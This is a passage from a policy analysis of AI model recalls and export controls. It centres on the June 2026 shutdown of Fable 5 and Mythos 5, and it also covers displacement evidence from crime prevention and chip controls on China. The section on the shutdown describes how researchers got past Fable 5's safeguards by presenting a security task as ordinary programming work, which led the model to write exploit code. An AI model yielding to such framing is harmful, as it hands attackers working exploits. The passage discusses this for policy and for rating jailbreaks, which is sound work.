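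The meaning of a marginal risk estimate depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a moving one that includes the riskiest models already available. With a moving baseline, each new model can look safe while total risk keeps growing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open-weight releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines, while most mature safety-critical industries compare the risk that remains after safeguards with acceptance criteria and a stable baseline.

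Despite these objections, the moving baseline is the right one for estimating e, because an attacker who loses a model will turn to what exists now, not to what existed in 2023. But a regulator cannot use it to judge whether the total risk has become too high, and a fixed baseline is better for that. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits against risks and leaves out risks that nobody has thought of.

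Testing models one at a time also hides what a broader rule could do. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous hosted models, each responsible for a fifth of all expected harm. A rule on only one of them, with b at 0.9, d at 0.8 and e at 1, cuts the total by less than 4%, because attackers move to the other. A rule on both leaves them only an open-weight model. If that model is half as harmful, the joint rule cuts the total by about 22%, roughly three times the sum of the two separate estimates. These numbers are invented too, but the pattern holds whenever the governed models are each other's nearest substitutes.

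### Trade-offs in health and safety rules

Other fields have studied displacement for decades. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener compared the "target risk" of a rule with the countervailing risks it creates. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, sets out the four types of countervailing risk. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Type | Kind of harm | People affected | What it could look like for AI |
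|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Thieves rob the same bank with a different model |
| Substitution | Different | Same | The bank loses a tool that prevented system failures |
| Transfer | Same | Different | Thieves rob a bank in another country |
| Transformation | Different | Different | A hospital loses the tool, and patients suffer when its software fails |

The book's case studies reached different conclusions. Graham found that US fuel economy standards led manufacturers to make smaller cars, which exposed people to more injury and death in crashes. Putnam and Wiener concluded that putting less chlorine in drinking water would lower the risk of cancer, but that the increase in waterborne disease would probably overwhelm the gain. A third study found that the cancer risk from toxins in fish was minute compared with the heart disease people could avoid by eating more fish.

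Two versions of one device can have very different side effects. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998; "iatrogenic" means caused by treatment) cites government figures showing that driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Deaths equalled about 1% of lives saved for driver-side airbags and about 20% for passenger-side airbags. Both did more good than harm, but a regulator who looked only at the combined figures would have missed how much worse the passenger-side ratio was.

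Wiener recommends maximising the target risk a rule removes minus the countervailing risk it adds, and the last term in the formula serves that purpose. He also warns against treating every claimed side effect as real. He lists many examples to show how common the problem is, but says some are no doubt exaggerated and is almost sure that risk regulation has done more good than harm overall.

Graham and Wiener also explained that regulators miss countervailing risks because a harm spread thinly over many people is easy to disregard, especially if it lies outside the regulator's remit. A trade ministry that restricts an AI model could overlook harm to software maintainers for the same reasons.

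### Metal detectors and terrorism

US airports installed metal detectors in 1973 to stop hijackings. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines what else changed, using quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. It combines vector autoregression, which estimates how each type of attack depends on past levels of all the types, with a test for a shift when a policy begins.

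Hijackings fell, as did incidents involving diplomats, which the detectors were not meant to prevent. But kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complicated attacks such as kidnappings. If each attack did equal damage, d × e would be about 1.

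A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, the review found about 6 fewer hijackings in each period, about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they are not five independent confirmations. Public Safety Canada, summarising the same review, notes that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

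The figures are counts of attacks, so they can hide a change in severity. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed well-protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people. This is the case where e is above 1. A regulator who counted only AI incidents could similarly mistake a shift from many small frauds to a few enormous ones for progress.

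### Displacement in crime prevention

The evidence from ordinary crime is more hopeful. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement and diffusion about equally often, as described earlier, and where displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the amount of crime prevented. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a later review of 43 studies covering larger areas, found that displacement was uncommon.

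Their figure of 26% for displacement is the share of checks in which reviewers saw evidence consistent with some displacement. It does not measure how much of the crime moved, so it is not an estimate of d. The 102 evaluations contained 574 checks, and a table from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down 572 of them.

| What might have shifted | Checks | Found displacement | Found benefits spreading |
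|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and spreading benefits are about equally common in the last row because of the checks for movement to a new place, which make up nearly half of the total. In the other 300 checks, displacement appears in 28% and spreading benefits in 17%. These are the better comparison, because a person who loses one AI model and picks up another is changing tactic rather than location. Most of those checks still found no displacement, though some may have gone unseen. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders can move to places with no data, or to offences such as internet fraud that are harder to detect.

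### What predicts displacement, and where AI differs

The Center says that whether crime moves depends largely on how motivated offenders are, what they are familiar with, and what other opportunities they have. Offenders who need money for drugs, for example, are more likely to move. The causes are similar in Commey's model, where attackers find substitutes faster when access is worth more to them, when they are better at searching, and when searching takes fewer resources. Displacement is therefore most likely when actors are determined, a close substitute exists, and switching is easy.

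Determined offenders matter more than their number suggests. The Center's slides divide offenders into 94% opportunists and 6% chronic or career criminals. Suppose a tenth of the opportunists and nine-tenths of the career criminals would switch. Only about 15% of all offenders would then switch, but if the career criminals cause half of the harm, the people who switch account for half of the blocked harm, and d should be 0.5. With the other numbers from the second case in the first table, the rule's benefit falls from 31% to 20%.

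Gomes expects a restriction to push less activity out of view if users can turn to a monitored cloud service at a subsidised price, although people who want to avoid oversight will still leave. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That figure does not show how many employees did so, but it suggests that some people who mean no harm will still break a ban if they have no good alternative.

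The analogy with crime and terrorism is weak, partly because the alternatives available to people who want to misuse AI improve every few months as open models catch up, whereas a burglar deterred from one street has much the same choice of other streets a year later. A rule's benefit may therefore shrink over time, which a study of its first few months would not show.

Displaced misuse is also harder to detect than displaced burglary. If a burglar moves to the next street, the victim there will probably still call the police, but someone who switches to a downloaded model leaves no record with a provider. A fall in recorded misuse after a rule takes effect is therefore weaker evidence of an actual reduction than a fall in recorded burglaries.

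The worst AI harms may also be too rare for averages to be very informative. Hundreds of checks on ordinary crime can show what usually happens, but a single theft as large as the Binance one could outweigh thousands of prevented frauds.

Better locks and metal detectors don't take any tools away from defenders, so the crime studies are little help in estimating l. Recalling an AI model may take away a tool that defenders use to find flaws, so a regulator has to ask defenders how quickly they could replace it.

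## Withdrawing a model already in use

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers. Evidence from this recall could fill in some terms of the formula.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. In its launch post, Anthropic warned that the safeguards on Fable 5 were stricter than ideal and would sometimes block harmless requests.

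Within three days, researchers at Amazon got around some of those safeguards by presenting a security task as ordinary programming work. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it also invests in the company and supplies it with computing power. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was already following Mythos because large US banks planned to use it.

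The two sides give different accounts of the day of tense calls that followed. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

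At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Lawyers disagree about whether using a hosted model counts as an export, but Anthropic complied. It could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide that evening. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working.

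The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after about 18 days.

The controls ended with conditions. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organisations. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners and some American ones.

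### The government's reasons

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. The government's case has to be pieced together from interviews, a social media post and one hearing in Congress.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had shown that a jailbreak of Fable 5 could make a "cyber weapon" work. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials went further, claiming that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber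 abilities of Mythos 5.

An anonymous source gave a second reason. According to *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), the government suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing office. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require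 them to.

Some observers suspected a different motive. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and the Defense Secretary publicly welcomed the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that the government did not regard other models as national security threats. A concern about cyber ability alone would not easily explain that view, unless the government believed that Fable 5 could do something its rivals could not.

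The closest thing to an independent check came from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the research report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws, and that turning the model's answers into test scripts had taken several manual steps. She concluded that the model was doing what defenders need. She said Anthropic was not paying her (Willison 2026, quoting The Atlantic).

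Moussouris is well qualified, but Anthropic chose her, and she had campaigned for years against broad export controls on security tools. She could judge only the report she saw, so her review does not cover any evidence officials may have had from five more companies or about Chinese access.

### Whether attackers had a substitute

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 added little marginal risk. In its later tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. For the harm in the Amazon report, e would then be about 1, because an attacker who lost Fable 5 could do the same damage with another model, and Kimi K2.7 would have remained available even if every American model had been recalled.

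Anthropic was a party to the dispute and had a lot of money at stake. But its claim is unusually easy to check, because anyone with the report could give the same code to the same models. The government had the report and published no contrary result.

A more important limit is that the tests compared other models' abilities only with what Fable 5 did in one report, not with everything a jailbroken Fable 5 might do. If a jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, as the officials told Fox Business, the other models would have been worse substitutes and e would have been lower.

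AISI's simulated attack on a company network gives a crude idea of how much lower. GPT-5.5 completed it half as often as the newer version of Mythos Preview. If real harm followed the same ratio, e would be about 0.5, and even if every attacker switched models, a recall would prevent half of the harm they would have done with the recalled one. So the disagreement over the recall is about the breadth of the jailbreak. Anthropic says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. The public evidence supports this, although most of it comes from Anthropic.

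The suspicion about China would need to be assessed separately. Cutting off someone who already had Mythos could do real good, because they would lose the strongest tool available. But that would not require switching off Fable 5 for everyone else. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners and could have closed the suspect account if anyone had identified it.

### Where ordinary users went

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) provides the best evidence of what Fable 5's users did next. It examines pull requests, or proposed changes to a project, from 297 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Claude Code can add a line to each pull request naming the model that helped.

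While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these developers' labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Most of the visible demand therefore moved to an older model from the same company, not to a rival. A list of substitutes for a recalled model should start with the same company's other models.

The developers did not slow down. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua also compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 4.3, so the estimate is not distinguishable from no effect.

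Accepted pull requests are a weak measure of quality, because in a sample of about 2,000, 95% were accepted by the same developers who submitted them. The study's data also don't show which developers moved to a competitor. The share of the group's pull requests with a Claude label fell from 16.5% in the three days before the suspension to about 7% during it. Some of that drop could be developers switching to other companies' agents, but the share was also about 7% before Fable 5 came out, so a brief burst of enthusiasm for the new model would explain the change just as well.

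When Fable 5 returned, only 26.9% of the labelled pull requests named it. The shutdown may have discouraged some people from using it, but the period included a public holiday and the launch of another Claude model, and Anthropic at first let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

Spending data show little lasting movement between companies. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that passes requests from its customers' software to many models. The table combines figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026) and two later editions of its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.

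| Month in 2026 | Anthropic's share of spending | DeepSeek's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April | 61% | Under 1% |
| May | 65% | 17% |
| June | 61% | 22.6% |
| July | 65% | Not given, but second-largest |

Vercel reported in August that Anthropic's share of spending through Vercel's gateway fell in June, the month of the shutdown, and recovered in July. The fall may be ordinary variation, because it only returned the share to its April level. Total spending through the gateway grew by 27% in June, so customers still spent about 19% more on Anthropic's models than in May.

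Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 one day after the shutdown, and its founder called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable". Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the shutdown had led businesses around the world to reconsider their dependence on American technology. Within two weeks, GLM-5.2 was among the gateway's top models by volume. The shutdown may have helped GLM-5.2, but the size of the effect cannot be determined from these figures, because Zhipu must have been preparing the launch before the order and the table shows that the rush to cheap open models began in May.

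One reason for the small effect is that Fable 5 was expensive and new. Tunguz cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, in which the model accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of its revenue from Ramp's customers a month after launch. Withdrawing a cheap model that had been part of companies' products for a year would disrupt far more companies.

Slower effects would not appear in these figures either. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that people outside the United States now have to choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker ones, mostly from China. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a research manager at the security firm Black Duck said security leaders had become wary of depending on AI services that could disappear from the global market.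 A company that acts on this worry might not change suppliers until its next contract.

### Where harmful users went

These figures don't separate attackers from other users. A criminal who moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 would look like any other customer, and one who moved to a downloaded model would not appear in the figures.

In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris asserts, without giving data, that adversaries carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models. The claim is plausible because attackers already use jailbreaks on many models, as Recorded Future's *The Shift* points out. Hua's results are weak evidence for it, because they concern developers who found Opus 4.8 good enough for everyday programming, not attackers looking for a flaw that only the strongest model can find.

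There may also have been little harmful use to displace, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, hardly long enough for criminals to start relying on it. Most of the harm the recall could prevent would have come from later use, so the recall's value depends on what changed before the model became available again.

### What changed before the model came back

Supporters of the order can point to several changes. Anthropic trained the new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique almost every time. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and said it would watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, contribute its own staff and computing power to testing, and warn the government promptly of serious jailbreaks.

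Sacks says Anthropic refused to act when asked, so an order was needed to get the fix. Anthropic denies refusing. Even if the denial is true, a company with its main product switched off has a strong reason to finish a repair quickly. Kessler suggested that the recall also affected other developers, telling Congress they now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme in the president's June executive order. If rivals now fix problems sooner to avoid the same treatment, the recall has also reduced risk from models it did not cover.

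The case is weaker than it looks. Anthropic described its promises as building on nearly two years of joint testing with the government, so it would probably have made some of them anyway. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI, which Kessler named as the government's assessor, did not think the original safeguards were poor.

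### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

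An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance when no repair is likely soon, but cannot lower it. If the answer to the first question is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is.

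That first question tests for marginal risk against a baseline that changes over time. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic found that other models could do everything in the report, so the Amazon technique would probably also score zero on Anthropic's draft scale, even though this jailbreak led to the shutdown of its product. The scale's moving baseline suits a decision about one model, but a government would still need a separate measure of the total risk.

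The scale would still have narrowed the argument in June. Officials who believed the jailbreak gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5 would have had to score it high on the first two questions, and others could have checked those scores.

### What the recall cost

Defenders lost both models for part of the summer. Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which gives Mythos models to organisations that look for flaws in important software, had about 150 members in more than 15 countries. Approved American members waited two weeks for Mythos 5, and the others waited longer. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* notes that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the programme's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

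The loss l was real, but this evidence is not enough to put a figure on it. Multiplying that rate by the length of the shutdown would not measure the damage, because the early results came from Mythos Preview. If members kept that model, they lost only the improvement that Mythos 5 had brought. Also, a flaw that a defender finds two weeks late does harm only if an attacker finds it during those two weeks.

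Some customers had no time to prepare. Legion LegalTech, which had built its service on Anthropic's models, sued the government on June 23 and told the court that the shutdown was making its business less viable.

The new classifier reduced Fable 5's performance even after the recall ended. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mercor, a company that tests AI models, ran the returning Fable 5 on its own benchmark of software work. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model solved 54.8% of the tasks, down about 10 percentage points from June, and that its lead over Opus 4.8 fell by roughly half, to 9.5 points.

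Almost all of the loss was in debugging from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores for connecting software components fell by two points, and scores on a separate test of professional office work hardly changed. Debugging is a large part of what defenders do, so the safeguard did the most harm to the people it was supposed to help. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that nobody could block the reported behaviour without making the model worse at repairing code.

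She also says that every American developer is now under pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being the next target. If she is right, the deterrent effect that Kessler described has a downside for users of models not named in the order.

### What a recall can do for each kind of release

A recall in June worked quickly because both models ran on servers that Anthropic and its business partners controlled. It would have gone differently for models released in other ways.

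| Release | What a recall can stop | What it cannot undo | A gentler remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Use by the developer's staff and agents, if the order covers internal use | Harm that an agent has already done | Cutting the model's internet access |
| Selected partners | Use by any or all partners | Flaws and attack code that a partner has already obtained | Dropping one partner |
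| General hosted access | Use by everyone, within hours | Attack code already written, and rival models trained on the model's answers | Blocking one kind of request |
| Open weights | Downloads from the main websites | Every copy already made | Publishing a safer version, which users may ignore |

Supporters of recalls face a difficulty because a total recall is easiest to carry out where a smaller measure may be enough. A provider that can withdraw a model can usually also change it. For open weights, neither a recall nor any smaller measure is reliable.

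A total recall still makes sense for a hosted model when nobody knows how to block the dangerous behaviour, when attackers are already using it, or when the provider will not cooperate. In June, the government believed it was dealing with a provider that would not cooperate.

### Recall powers in the European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU. The article requires only that a recall be "necessary and appropriate", which leaves the Commission wide discretion.

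Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem during that dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A provider that ignores a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers were to begin on August 2, 2026, too late for the June case.

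A binding offer would have suited the Fable 5 dispute well, because the dispute ended in a similar settlement, reached privately after the shutdown. The EU's procedure puts negotiation first, but it depends on the provider's cooperation and may be too slow during an attack. The Commission's authority also covers only the EU market. If it had ordered a recall of Fable 5, a provider that could tell where its users were could have kept serving users elsewhere, and an attacker might have needed only to disguise their location.

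### Remedies short of a recall

The government could have asked Anthropic to disable one function, which is roughly what the new classifier did. The other 18 days of the case concern the model's other functions, which nobody had complained about. Disabling one function works poorly when its harmful and harmless uses are nearly the same, as with finding flaws in code, because the block stops both.

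Narrowing access keeps a model available to people whom the provider or the government trusts, as the partial restoration of Mythos 5 did on June 26. The original order also allowed Americans to use both models, and it became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A regulator that wants this option in an emergency has to make sure beforehand that providers can verify the relevant facts about their users. Such checks would reduce users' privacy and convenience even if no emergency ever came.

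A deadline gives the provider time to repair the fault while the model stays in use, but attackers may learn the technique before the repair is ready. A deadline is therefore safest when few people know the technique and it allows little extra harm. The Amazon technique had not been published when the order came, which favours a deadline of days rather than 90 minutes. Evidence that a hostile group already had access would favour acting at once.

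Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, arranges remedies like these in order of severity:

| What the review finds | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| A moderate increase in what misusers can do | Conditions on use, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can get past | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required repair |
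| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The difficulty in June was agreeing on which row applied. Anthropic would have put the Amazon technique in the first row, while Sacks's description of a cyber weapon fits one of the last two. A list of remedies is of little use unless someone can make a judgement of the facts that both sides have to accept.

### A review agency and the risk of capture

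Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, wants Congress to create an agency that would normally review powerful models for 30 days before release. If a claimed threat was urgent, the agency would have 72 hours to check that specific claim and could then order a temporary measure. The order would lapse after 30 days unless the agency produced a written determination backed by independent validation. Companies could challenge the order in court.

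The Atlantic Council's analysis would have CAISI assess the model and let the export control bureau restrict it by emergency order only after a written finding from CAISI. The finding would have to show broad, ongoing harm and reach Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The expiry date would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted well under 30 days. The requirement for a finding would have made more difference, because officials would have had to write down what they thought the jailbreak could do, and Anthropic could have contested it. But a standard of "ongoing harm" might stop a government from acting on a dangerous jailbreak until someone had used it.

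Critics object that such an agency would come to serve the AI companies it was supposed to supervise. It would depend on them for technical knowledge and access to models, and it would rely partly on private evaluators who might want the companies' business. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, told Axios that regulation "should never come from industry", even though the government currently lacks the ability to do the work.

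Rasser replies that the system is already captured. In June a competitor took a private report to a cabinet secretary, and officials acted on it privately without publishing any independent validation. The proposed agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms. The agency would publish its findings, use several competing evaluators and limit moves between its jobs and industry. Its money would come from Congress instead of fees, and its powers would expire unless Congress renewed them.

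This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but it does not establish Rasser's stronger claim that an agency would carry strictly less risk of capture. The June order was conspicuous, and within weeks members of Congress were questioning the official responsible. An agency that gradually became too lenient in its routine reviews would attract much less attention. Publishing the agency's findings is the most useful of Rasser's safeguards here, because outsiders could then compare its judgements with what the models later did.

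Funding may be the harder problem. CAISI, which Rasser would use as the technical core, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, a US research group, estimates that a properly equipped version would need about $84 million a year. A 72-hour review is realistic only if the agency has already tested the model and can compare the new claim with its own results. Without those results, it would have to choose between the company's account and the accuser's, as officials did in June.

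## Controlling exports of chips, weights and access

The June order was an unusual export control because it restricted the use of a model on its developer's own servers. Most American export controls on AI apply to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that Kessler heads, can publish a rule requiring a licence for a whole class of items. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. As Rozenshtein noted in Lawfare, BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it sent one to Anthropic.

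Export controls can cover chips, model weights or access to hosted models, and the time it takes to find a substitute differs greatly among them. A user who loses access to a hosted model can open an account with a rival provider the same day, and anyone with a fast connection can download open weights within hours. A country that loses its supply of advanced chips may need years to make its own.

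### Evidence that chip controls slow China

A chip does no harm by itself, so restricting chip exports lowers risk only if the buyer then trains weaker models, trains them later or runs fewer copies of them.

China has far less computing power than the United States. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the leading American designer, and Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work.

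In another study, Epoch AI attributes Huawei's shortage largely to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use, and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but its advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Multiplying the two figures for each year suggests that Nvidia's lead in total computing power will fall only from roughly 200 times to roughly 100 times.

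These gaps do not measure the effect of the controls, because China might have been well behind without them. A better measure compares what China could buy with what it can make. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it computing power that its own factories could not match before 2028 or 2029. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its estimate fits Epoch AI's figures. If the estimate is right, refusing those sales would deny China the equivalent of at least two years of progress by its own chipmakers.

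### Ways around chip controls

A Chinese developer that cannot buy the chips it wants has several alternatives. The times in the table are rough judgements based on how each alternative works, not measurements.

| Substitute | How soon a developer could use it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Weeks to months | Supply, and the risk of seizure |
| Computing rented abroad | Days, if a provider has room | The provider can identify and refuse the customer |
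| Domestic chips | Already, for running models; years, for matching the largest American training runs | Memory, speed and poor software |
| More efficient training | Gradually | American developers can use the same methods |
| Copying a model's abilities from its answers | Weeks to months | The developer needs access to the model |

**Smuggling** could not close China's gap with the United States in total computing power. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia in 2028. But one training run needs only a small part of a country's computing power, so a smuggled shipment that hardly changes the national total could matter a great deal to one company. Nobody outside the smuggling trade can say how large it is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government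 cannot know how China is getting around its controls without a know-your-customer scheme, which would require suppliers to identify their buyers.

**Renting** lets a Chinese company use a chip that never enters China. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted that no rule capped how much computing power a customer could rent remotely, even on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Cloud companies do not publish how much China rents. BIS began to close this route on November 16, 2026, when it issued an interim rule covering certain foreign data centres that provide remote access to computing power, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

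Closing the route completely may not be the best policy. A company that sells a chip can't track it afterward, but a cloud provider can identify its customer, watch for signs of a very large training run and cut the customer off. In the formula, a developer that moves from bought chips to rented ones has switched to a substitute with a lower e, if someone monitors the rented machines. If the November rule pushes that developer to smuggled or domestic chips instead, the United States loses that visibility.

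**Domestic chips** already handle much of the work of running models, which is easier than training them. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, which Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. That model would have about a third as many parameters as Kimi K3, though parameter count is a crude guide to a model's ability.

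Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and badly documented. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them, and will accept higher costs with domestic chips when they can't.

**More efficient training** reduces the number of chips a developer needs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive models. Better methods also help American developers, who have far more chips, so efficiency lets China reach a given level of ability sooner without necessarily closing the gap.

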